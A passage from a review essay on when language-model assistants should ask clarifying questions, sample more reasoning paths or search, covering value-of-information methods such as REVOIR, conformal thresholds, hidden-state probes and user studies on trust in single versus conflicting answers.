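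An ordinary reply takes one model call. For the flashlight question, the search procedure of Nan and colleagues takes 22, plus a web search. Twenty of those calls sample two rounds of ten paths, one diagnoses the split, and one names the missing concept. If the answers are free text, the system must also group them by meaning. A 6–4 split takes up to 14 comparisons, each in two directions, though a small model can make them quickly.

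Most of this computing goes to questions that don't need help. If one question in five crosses the threshold, the average is 12.4 calls per question, ten of them in the first round of sampling. In the retrieval experiments, disagreement triggers were only about one point more accurate than always searching, which takes one call and one search per question.

Sampling fewer paths doesn't reduce the number of model calls much if the analysis is elaborate. DDRG, the method from Liu and colleagues, samples only three paths, but its graphs, checks and rewriting can bring the total to about 11 calls. With Qwen2.5 7B, it generated 3,869 probe questions for a net gain of 34 correct answers, or about 114 questions per answer gained.

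Delay adds up differently because the ten paths can run at the same time, so the user waits only for the slowest. But the diagnosis has to wait for all the paths to finish, and the search has to wait for the diagnosis. If each call takes ten seconds and a search takes two, the flashlight procedure takes 42 seconds no matter how many computers are available.

Of the resources that extra samples and questions use, the user's time is the hardest to value. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that most of the burden falls on the user and that computing is a minor expense by comparison. That seems right for an assistant helping one person with an important task, but less obviously so for a free service answering millions of routine questions, where ten calls instead of one could multiply the bill.

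### The value of information

The benefit to set against these costs is the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning something before acting. Decision theorists developed the idea in the 1960s. For a question to the user, it is

value = (average, over the possible replies, of the best expected reward after the reply) − (best expected reward now).

Suppose a question has two readings, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the system gets a reward of 1 for answering the right one and 0 otherwise. If it answers now, it picks the more likely reading, and its expected reward is 0.6. If it asks which reading is right and the user replies clearly, its reward is 1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward by 0.4, so the system should ask if the penalty for asking is less than 0.4.

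Asking has no value if both readings lead to the same answer. For example, a user who asks whether Canada's prime minister in 1920 was a Conservative could mean Borden, who served in the first half of the year, or Meighen, who served in the second, but both were Conservatives. The entropy over what the user means is still 0.97 bits. The table shows how the value of asking changes in other invented cases.

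| Case | Expected reward now | Expected reward after asking | Value of asking | Entropy of the readings (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40, different answers | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 60–40, same answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 60–40, but the system can state both answers for a penalty of 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| 60–40, but the model is right only 70% of the time on either reading | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.97 |
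| 95–5, and acting on the wrong reading scores −10 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.29 |

The last case might be a request to delete "the old backups", where a wrong guess destroys something the user needs. It has the lowest entropy in the table, but it is the case where asking the user is worth the most. An entropy threshold of 0.89 bits would trigger a question in the first four cases but not in this one.

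Before costs are subtracted, the value of information can't be negative if the system's beliefs are sound and it chooses the best action after the reply, because it can always ignore what it learns. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a version of this result and show that the value is zero if the system would do the same thing whatever the user said.

The same reasoning applies to checks that don't involve the user. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a system that finds a disputed claim, runs the checks most likely to distinguish the candidate values, and stops when more checks are unlikely to change the outcome. The system uses a model's judgement, not a calculation, to estimate how informative each check would be.

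### A system that weighs asking against acting

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues turned the value of information into a working system called REVOIR. At each turn of a conversation, it goes through these steps:

1. A language model proposes five hypotheses about what the user wants and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The scores, rescaled to add up to one, serve as probabilities.
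2. The model drafts an answer and rates it against each hypothesis. The average rating, weighted by the probabilities, is the expected reward for answering now.
3. The model writes five possible questions. For each, it simulates the reply of a user with each of the five intentions, updates the probabilities, and estimates the reward for answering after that reply.
4. The system subtracts the costs and asks the best question if that has a higher value than answering now.

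Users state how many words they are willing to read and write per message. A message within that budget has no penalty, and the penalty for a longer one rises steadily with length, reaching 1 at twice the budget. With a budget of 50 words for the user, a 75-word reply has a penalty of 0.5. This rule discourages long exchanges but doesn't penalize interruption itself, since a ten-word question has no penalty.

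In their main test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with two entropy-based methods on CondAmbigQA, which has 2,000 ambiguous questions from the same source as AmbigQA. One method keeps asking until the entropy of its belief distribution falls below a threshold. The other decides whether to ask or answer by estimating how much a question would reduce that entropy, minus a penalty for asking. GPT-4o mini played a user who had one reading of the question in mind, and a language model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. With GPT-5.4 mini running all three methods, the entropy-based methods scored close to REVOIR on correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

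The most detailed results are for Llama 3.1 8B. In the middle columns, the conversation ends with the system's answer. In the last two columns, the user can correct a wrong answer, and "exchanges" counts both questions and corrections. In the "vote" rows, the model instead samples several decisions about whether to ask or answer, and the system follows the majority.

| Method | Questions | Correctness | Exchanges, with corrections | Correctness, with corrections |
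|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.94 | 0.537 | 2.24 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest budget | 5.57 | 0.553 | 3.85 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, smallest budget | 1.96 | 0.526 | 3.63 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, largest budget | 9.06 | 0.536 | 10.21 | 0.556 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.86 | 0.522 | 11.86 | 0.541 |
| One sampled decision | 3.80 | 0.541 | 5.09 | 0.568 |
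| Vote over 5 decisions | 5.28 | 0.545 | 6.47 | 0.562 |
| Vote over 10 decisions | 5.02 | 0.553 | 6.82 | 0.560 |
| Vote over 15 decisions | 5.28 | 0.548 | 6.50 | 0.568 |
| Vote over 20 decisions | 5.63 | 0.564 | 7.18 | 0.552 |

The differences in correctness are small. Even a model that was given the right answer and rephrased it scored only 0.619, so asking questions could improve the score only a little. The number of questions differs much more, which is the better argument for REVOIR.

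Voting didn't improve steadily with more samples. Voting over twenty decisions scored highest when the answer was final, but when the user could correct the answer, it scored second-lowest among the methods that ask questions. It used about 74,000 tokens per conversation, compared with 2,600 for a single decision. REVOIR, at its smallest budget, used 10,600. It was about as accurate as a single decision and asked roughly two fewer questions, so it used about 4,300 extra tokens for each question it avoided.

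Longer reasoning wasn't a substitute either. When GPT-5.4 mini decided for itself whether to ask, it asked very few questions at any reasoning effort above "low", with little or no consistent gain in correctness. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model uses the extra tokens to write a better answer instead of checking whether it has understood the request. A developer who raises the reasoning effort may therefore have a greater need for an external trigger for asking questions.

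In a second test, REVOIR planned cooking tasks for a simulated user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions asked about five times as many questions but satisfied 44%. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than a system that asked at every opportunity, so the extra questions did not lead to better results.

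#### What the comparison leaves open

The entropy in these experiments measures the spread of the model's proposed intentions, while the earlier triggers measure the spread of its sampled answers. For the question about Conservatives, two intentions would give an entropy of 0.97 bits and prompt a needless question. The sampled answers would all be "yes", so a trigger based on answer disagreement would correctly not prompt one. The entropy threshold may also have prompted too many questions because the model had to list five distinct intentions at every turn, even after the user had made the meaning clear. A trigger based on answers would avoid some of these mistakes, but it would still not account for the burden of asking or the stakes of a wrong answer.

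Listing several answers can also work better than asking. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, direct answers scored higher than every method that could ask, provided the model used more than minimal reasoning. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it named the actors in four versions. The scoring rules didn't penalise length, so the result overstates how much users would like such answers. It still fits the third row of the table of invented cases: a clarifying question adds little when an answer can cover every reading in a few lines.

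Nguyen-Hien and colleagues simulated the users and made some of them less cooperative. When the user brushed off 20% of questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess," REVOIR still gave the most accurate final answers. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful mainly because it leads to a better one.

### When corrections are cheap

In many conversations, the user can simply correct a wrong answer, so the system doesn't have to resolve every doubt before answering. In the 60–40 example, the user always has to write one reply if the system asks first, but has to write a correction only 40% of the time if it answers first. Either way, the user ends up with the right answer, so answering first is better unless a correction takes more than 2.5 times as much effort as a reply.

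REVOIR takes this into account. At its largest budget, allowing corrections cut the average number of questions from 5.57 to 2.58 and total exchanges from 5.57 to 3.85. At the smallest budget, questions fell from 1.94 to 1.00, but corrections brought the total up to 2.24. With the entropy threshold, allowing corrections raised the number of questions from 3.86 to 9.91, and there were about two corrections as well.

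The argument holds only if the user notices the mistake. The student with the letter from October 1920 would have no reason to doubt "Borden". Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people read 89 of the conversations and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. These readers accepted ten of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected. In six of the cases where the simulated user was stricter, the researchers found that the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users would therefore correct fewer mistakes than the simulated one did.

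A system can make mistakes easier to spot by stating its assumption, as in "Robert Borden, if you mean before 10 July". The few extra words give the student what they need to correct a mistake. This doesn't help when the action can't be undone, as with the backups, so asking first is still better there.

### Asking well in a few turns

If users will answer only a few questions, those questions need to be good. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to ask better questions about images that a user wants to create. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between one and 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. A simulated user with the full description answered the model's questions. The model then wrote its own description, and its reward was the share of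 the missing details it recovered.

In tests with one question per missing detail, training raised the share of missing details recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the models couldn't ask questions, the trained one recovered 13.6% and the original 14.8%, so the improvement came from the questions, not from better guessing.

Some simulated users lost patience and stopped early. The chance that a user had stopped after b of B possible questions was (b/B)^1.5, so about 35% would stop by the fifth of ten. The trained model still recovered 69.1% of the details from these users. A model trained with impatient users from the start recovered slightly less, 65.9%, even though that training might have taught it to ask the most important questions first.

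The trained models were worse at deciding when to stop asking questions. When they made that choice themselves, they got on average 0.45 to 4.78 fewer answers than under the rule of one question per missing detail, and recovery fell by 7 to 13 points.

Pranav M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment with 76 people and 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph and wrote a prompt to recreate it. The original or the trained model then asked up to 15 questions, and the participant could stop at any time.

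| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the exchange | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time (seconds) | 534 | 440 |
| Tokens used by the model | 5,563 | 2,698 |
| Gain in image similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained model asked longer questions and got longer replies, so conversations contained 37% more words, but people finished 18% sooner. Training saved some effort, which a word count would miss and a question count would overstate. The gains in similarity are small on a scale where identical images score 1. The researchers didn't ask whether participants found the task less tiring.

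These figures also give a rough idea of how many questions people will answer. Participants answered a median of three per round, even though the researchers paid them and offered a bonus for good results. People who only want a quick answer would probably tolerate fewer. The model never measured disagreement, so the study doesn't test it as a trigger for asking questions, but the results suggest that a system should ask only about its largest uncertainties.

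### Sampling fewer paths

The simplest way to reduce computation is to stop sampling early instead of generating ten paths for every question. If the system takes the majority answer from ten paths, it can stop once six agree, because the rest can't change the result. *Learning When to Sample* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method called dynamic voting, which stops when enough paths agree. Other methods, including the one in *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026), also take into account how reliable each response seems.

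Early stopping suits voting better than it suits a disagreement trigger. Suppose a model answers "Borden" 60% of the time and "Meighen" 40%, and the system stops whenever the first three paths agree. It will then miss the disagreement 28% of the time, compared with 0.6% if it always sampled ten paths. This does little harm to a vote, since "Borden" would usually have won anyway. But the user loses the only sign that the question had two readings. Early stopping also requires sampling paths one at a time or in small batches, so it saves computation but makes some users wait longer.

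#### Deciding from one path

Xiong and colleagues' system uses a single finished path to decide whether to sample more. After each sentence of the reasoning, it records the probability the model assigns to each answer option, the model's uncertainty about the next words, and features of the text such as hedging. A small neural network uses the whole sequence of records to estimate the chance that the answer is right. If that chance is too low, the system samples more paths and uses dynamic voting.

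A separate network was trained for each of five models on medical exam questions, then tested on those and three other question sets. The method used 71.7% fewer tokens than always sampling ten paths, with a loss of 0.41 points of accuracy, and 36.6% fewer than more efficient multi-path sampling, with a loss of 0.31 points. For GPT-OSS 20B, the best threshold ranged from 0.20 on mathematics to 0.80 on general knowledge, so a developer would need labelled examples of each new kind of question to set it.

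The method requires token probabilities, and Xiong and colleagues tested it only on multiple-choice questions. It also learns to predict errors, not ambiguity, so it is probably a better filter for deciding when to search than when to ask.

#### Reading the model's internal state

Once trained, a probe can estimate disagreement without sampling. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, sampled ten answers to each of many training questions, computed the semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The probe reads the hidden state once, either at the end of an answer or, slightly less accurately, at the end of the question, before the model has written anything.

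The probes predicted high semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. They were worse than ten real samples at detecting wrong answers, but training them required no answer key. On kinds of questions not in the training data, they beat probes trained on correctness by 2 to 10 AUROC points.

One experiment suggests that a system could also use a probe to check whether a search had resolved the disagreement, instead of sampling ten more paths. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a passage that contained the answer, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's estimates fell too.

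*When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) extends these probes to code, grouping programs by what they do. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trains probes on whether the final answer was right and finds that their confidence is well calibrated on new problems. CLAIM and AdaSearch also move the repeated sampling into training, but they train the model itself to decide whether to ask or search.

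A probe has the same blind spots as the score it predicts. It also produces no alternative answers for the system to compare when working out what to ask. It may work best as a first filter. If the probe flags one question in five and only those go through the 22-call procedure, the average falls from 12.4 calls to 5.2. Developers who use a model through a company's interface usually can't see its hidden states, so this option is mainly for those who run open models.

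### Setting a threshold with a stated error rate

Every method so far needs a threshold, which most researchers choose by trial and error. Conformal prediction instead sets the threshold from labelled examples so that errors stay below a chosen rate. Customer-service chatbots match each message to one of a fixed list of intents, such as reporting a lost card. In *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*, den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues (2024) used conformal prediction to decide when such a chatbot should ask what the user meant.

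Suppose a bank has 99 labelled messages that it didn't use for training, and wants the right intent to be among the chatbot's candidates at least 90% of the time. The calculation works like this:

1. For each message, take the probability that the classifier gave to the correct intent and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the classifier was badly wrong.
2. Sort the scores and take the one at position (99 + 1) × 0.9, which is the 90th. Say it is 0.85.
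3. For a new message, keep every intent whose score is at most 0.85, meaning that its probability is at least 0.15.

If the possible intents for a new message have probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, the first two remain and the chatbot asks which one the user meant. If only one remains, the chatbot goes ahead without asking. If more than seven remain, it asks the user to rephrase or passes the conversation to a person.

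The guarantee requires the labelled messages and the new ones to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mix of users and requests. If the bank launches a new product and people start asking about it, the guarantee no longer applies. It also holds only on average. If a tenth of messages were rare ones, the candidates could include the right intent for 95% of common messages but only 45% of rare ones, and the overall rate would still be 90%.

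Across seven datasets, the candidates included the right intent about as often as guaranteed, but the number of questions varied widely. On a simple set with 12 intents, the candidates included the right intent 99% of the time, and the system asked no questions. On real messages to a Dutch bank, they included it 91% of the time, but the system asked roughly two-thirds of users to choose among an average of 3.5 intents and gave up on another 11%. Conformal prediction controls how often the right intent is missing, but that control can require asking users many questions. Whether that is acceptable again depends on the value of information.

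In these experiments, the probabilities came from a classifier that scored every possible intent. Sampled reasoning paths could also supply them, with the share of paths that reach each answer as its probability, but an answer that no path reaches would get a probability of zero. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, none of Qwen's three paths was correct on 864 of 4,868 questions (about 18%), so no threshold on those paths could have kept the right answer among the candidates more than about 82% of the time. A developer who wanted a 90% guarantee would have to sample more paths or get candidates elsewhere, such as from a search or another model.

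## Studies of how people respond to disagreement and to questions

The value of showing users a disagreement among reasoning paths, or of asking them about it, depends on how they react. They may accept a single answer too easily, distrust a system that gives two, or tire of questions. Researchers have studied these reactions in separate experiments with different tasks, so the results cannot be ranked directly.

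### One confident answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Each saw 40 exam or trivia questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. The 122 who read the models' ordinary explanations were little better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with an average AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. Confidence scores computed from the models' token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78. The explanations therefore left out useful information about which answers to doubt.

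Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. To simulate a model whose wording reflects its confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings for which the two happened to match. In this subset, people were better at judging whether the model's answers were right, but their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. Most participants didn't know the subjects, so learning that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find a better one. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

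Trust in a single answer also starts high. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that participants in one experiment followed a model's advice 83% of the time on the first trial. Their reliance fell only when feedback revealed the model's failures, and users of a real assistant often don't get that feedback.

An explanation can also make people less likely to ask follow-up questions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. A fictional model answered half of them correctly. When the model gave a correct answer with no explanation or sources, 71% of participants wrote a follow-up question. With an explanation, only 28% did, whether the answer was right or wrong. A system therefore can't rely on users to notice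 that something is missing.

Explanations raised agreement with correct answers from 67% to 78%, and with wrong ones from 78% to 83%. Adding links to sources to a bare answer worked better, raising agreement with correct answers to 73% and lowering agreement with wrong ones to 68%, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. This favours searching, since a search gives the user something to check. However, the sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of a model's citations.

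### Several conflicting answers

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. After answering, participants read one, two or three passages that answered the same question, then responded to three questions about what they had read. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany.

People who saw conflicting passages rated the AI's ability about 0.16 standard deviations lower, after statistical adjustment. They were also less willing to give up their own answer. The table shows how many participants who started with a different answer switched to the one most passages gave. It leaves out pairs of conflicting passages because they have no majority answer.

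| Passages | Switched from a wrong answer to the correct majority | Switched from the correct answer to a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|
| One, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Three, with one dissenting | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

A dissenting passage reduced switching by about 25 percentage points whether the majority was right or wrong. It kept some people from abandoning a correct answer, but it also kept others from correcting a mistake. The groups are small, particularly in the last column. Still, when few people can answer a question, the majority is likely to correct more people than it misleads, unless it is usually wrong.

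Lee and colleagues also conclude that conflict improved comprehension, but the evidence for this is weaker. Average scores were similar with and without conflict, and the benefit appears only after adjusting for other factors, including the share of correct passages. With two passages, that adjustment can't isolate the effect of conflict, because the passages conflict exactly when half of them are correct. With three passages, conflict can be separated from the share of correct passages, but its effect on comprehension wasn't significant. Several participants who read three passages followed the majority.

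Kim and colleagues' experiment also provides evidence about contradictions within one reply. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. None of the explanations for correct answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether people would also have rejected correct answers with contradictory explanations.

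A later experiment with Theta, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), also found that people relied less on inconsistent replies. Reliance on these replies was 62%, and 57% among people who had first watched a video presenting language models as machines. The effect seems repeatable, but these studies used models from 2024 or earlier.

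In interviews before Kim and colleagues' main experiment, a participant asked ChatGPT whether Tesla introduced its first car before Dropbox was founded. The model first gave 2008 as the year of the car, then 2006. The participant noticed the conflict, checked individual facts over three more exchanges, and reached the right answer. Participants in the main experiment could write a follow-up question but never received a reply, so the experiment could not measure the benefit of following up on an inconsistency.

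### Visible agreement

If a system shows when its paths disagree, users will probably also notice when they agree. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested how showing agreement or disagreement affected 240 people judging used-car prices. An AI system assessed each car from its photographs and its specifications, then combined the two assessments into one recommendation. The researchers chose cases so that the recommendation was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. People followed the recommendation more often when they were shown that the assessments agreed, but showing disagreement had no effect on their decisions.

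Disagreement had no effect in the car study, which seems to conflict with the Nobel experiment. This may be because the car system still gave an overall recommendation, while the Nobel passages left readers to judge for themselves. If so, a small note about dissent beneath a majority answer may have little effect on readers.

Trusting agreement was a mistake in the car experiment only because the researchers had made agreement uninformative. Arana and colleagues found that agreement among sampled answers usually is informative. But showing people this agreement would also make a wrong answer more persuasive when all the samples give it.

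In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people predict someone's income bracket, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a person wanted a second date. Participants received advice from one, three or five AI systems, each right 70% of the time. They made better decisions with a small panel than with a single adviser, but larger panels brought no further gain. Strong consensus led people to rely on the advice too much, a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, and wide disagreement caused confusion. GPT-4o wrote the advisers' explanations, but the advisers themselves were decision trees trained on the same data, so they could share mistakes, as sampled reasoning paths can.

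People also tend to side with whichever answer matches their own. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help usually missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt correct advice. When one AI system confirmed a team's wrong answer, that figure rose to 64.5%. A student who already believes that Borden was prime minister throughout 1920 might likewise feel confirmed by seeing "Borden" and "Meighen" side by side.

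Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, stating what the conflict means for reliability, and explaining the conflict instead of arguing for each side. They didn't test these ideas, but the methods that trace a split to a particular fact could supply the explanation. A reader learns much more from "Borden until 10 July, then Meighen" than from two passages that each argue for one name.

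### When people ask each other

Human conversation might help show when a system should ask. Testoni and Fernández (2024), in *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, examined CoDraw, a set of about 10,000 dialogues in which one person describes a clip-art scene and another tries to draw it. About 40% of the dialogues contain a clarifying question, and those dialogues average 2.2 such questions each.

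People often didn't ask about missing details. In 2,274 opening instructions, the describer mentioned an object without giving its size, but only about 6% of the replies asked about size. When the location was missing, about 24% asked about it. Some of the people who didn't ask may have guessed, or expected to learn more later.

Testoni and Fernández then compared rules for deciding when a drawing model should ask about size. The model was a small neural network that generated no reasoning paths, and its entropy measured how evenly it divided its probability among small, medium and large. Software answered each question correctly from the original scene.

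| When the model asked | Objects drawn at the right size | Similarity to the original scene (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 76.9% | 3.31 |
| Where people had asked about size | 77.3% | 3.31 |
| Where a predictor trained on people's questions chose | 80.1% | 3.34 |
| At high entropy, strict threshold | 82.4% | 3.36 |
| At high entropy, loose threshold | 87.3% | 3.40 |

The loose threshold produced about 3.5 questions per dialogue, so part of its advantage comes from asking more. But when Testoni and Fernández compared rules at the same number of questions, asking at high entropy still worked better than asking at random turns. The predictor trained on people's questions did about as well as random choice. People ask when they are unsure, and the model was unsure at different points. This supports basing a trigger on a model's own uncertainty, though the experiment doesn't show how well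 the result applies to sampled answers from a modern language model.

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) compares people with language models in 100 dialogues about building block structures in Minecraft, where one person gives instructions and another builds. The dialogues contain 182 clarifying questions, often about missing details such as colour or orientation, but builders almost never asked what an ambiguous word such as "that" referred to. They usually acted on a guess and then checked it with a question such as "like that?"

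Many of these ambiguities were harmless, as in "that's perfect", but some guesses led to extra work. One builder misunderstood "the previous one" and had to redo the work. Given the same conversation, a language model asked which of two places was meant. On 16 phrases that could refer to more than one object or place, the original builders asked no relevant questions, while Llama 3.3 70B asked five and DeepSeek-R1 8B asked three. The comparison favours the models because they were prompted to ask whenever an instruction might be unclear. One person judged whether the questions were relevant, and Madge and colleagues didn't test whether the answers would have improved the building.

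Guessing and then checking makes sense when blocks are easy to move, just as answering first makes sense for an assistant when mistakes are easy to correct.

### How many questions people will accept

These dialogues give a rough standard for how often people working together ask questions. People asked about 0.9 clarifying questions per dialogue in CoDraw and about 1.8 in Minecraft, where they also made 2.2 requests for confirmation. With the strict threshold, the drawing model asked about one question per dialogue, and the share of objects it drew at the right size was 5.5 percentage points higher than the silent model's. A trigger may therefore be useful even if the model doesn't ask much more often than a person would.

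People may be less patient with questions from software than from a human partner, though. In the image experiment by Pranav M R and colleagues, paid participants answered a median of three questions per round, which is still the best figure for how many questions people will answer from an assistant. Someone who wants a quick fact could retype the question or open a search engine instead of answering.

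None of these studies recorded how many users of an everyday service ignore a clarifying question, reply without resolving the doubt, or give up. A service could measure this by asking a clarifying question to a random half of the users whose requests crossed its disagreement threshold and answering the rest directly. It would need to track whether users got what they wanted as well as whether they replied, since people can answer a question they find tiresome.

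### The case for a single answer

The strongest evidence for giving one answer is that people who saw disagreement doubted correct majority answers as well as wrong ones. Lee and colleagues recommend a single output when a model is more than 90% accurate, and two when it is less accurate. Many current models would exceed 90% on everyday factual questions. But average accuracy is a crude basis for the decision, because a model that is right 95% of the time can still be unreliable on the questions where its reasoning paths disagree. A system with a disagreement trigger can give one answer by default and add a second only when the paths disagree.

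Lower trust doesn't always change what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that showed the claims and evidence behind answers about scholarly papers. Its 26 participants reported less trust in the language model, but how much they relied on it did not change significantly. The sample was too small to rule out a modest change. Ratings of an AI's ability, like those in the Nobel experiment, therefore may not reliably predict whether people would stop using a system that expresses uncertainty.

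A system can also use disagreement without displaying it. If a search resolves the disagreement, the user can receive one answer with a source. A non-expert then doesn't have to choose between two confident passages, which is roughly what the Nobel experiment required. Lee and colleagues didn't let participants look anything up, and the Kim and Steyvers experiments also restricted outside searches, so all three made it harder than usual to check a doubtful answer.

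Short experiments leave out other things that could favour either side. Participants had little to lose from a wrong answer, and paid readers may study three passages more patiently than someone in a hurry. Most used the system only once, so they could not learn whether to trust its warnings. With repeated use, people might come to value the warnings or ignore them, depending on how often the flagged answers turned out to be wrong.

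The researchers also supplied the questions, so participants had no intended meaning of their own for a clarifying question to uncover. In the Nobel experiment, one of the conflicting answers was always false, which gave readers a reason to think less of the AI. On the Canadian question, both names are correct, so a reply can give each with its dates without error. These experiments did not test whether people would trust such a reply less than a plain "Borden".
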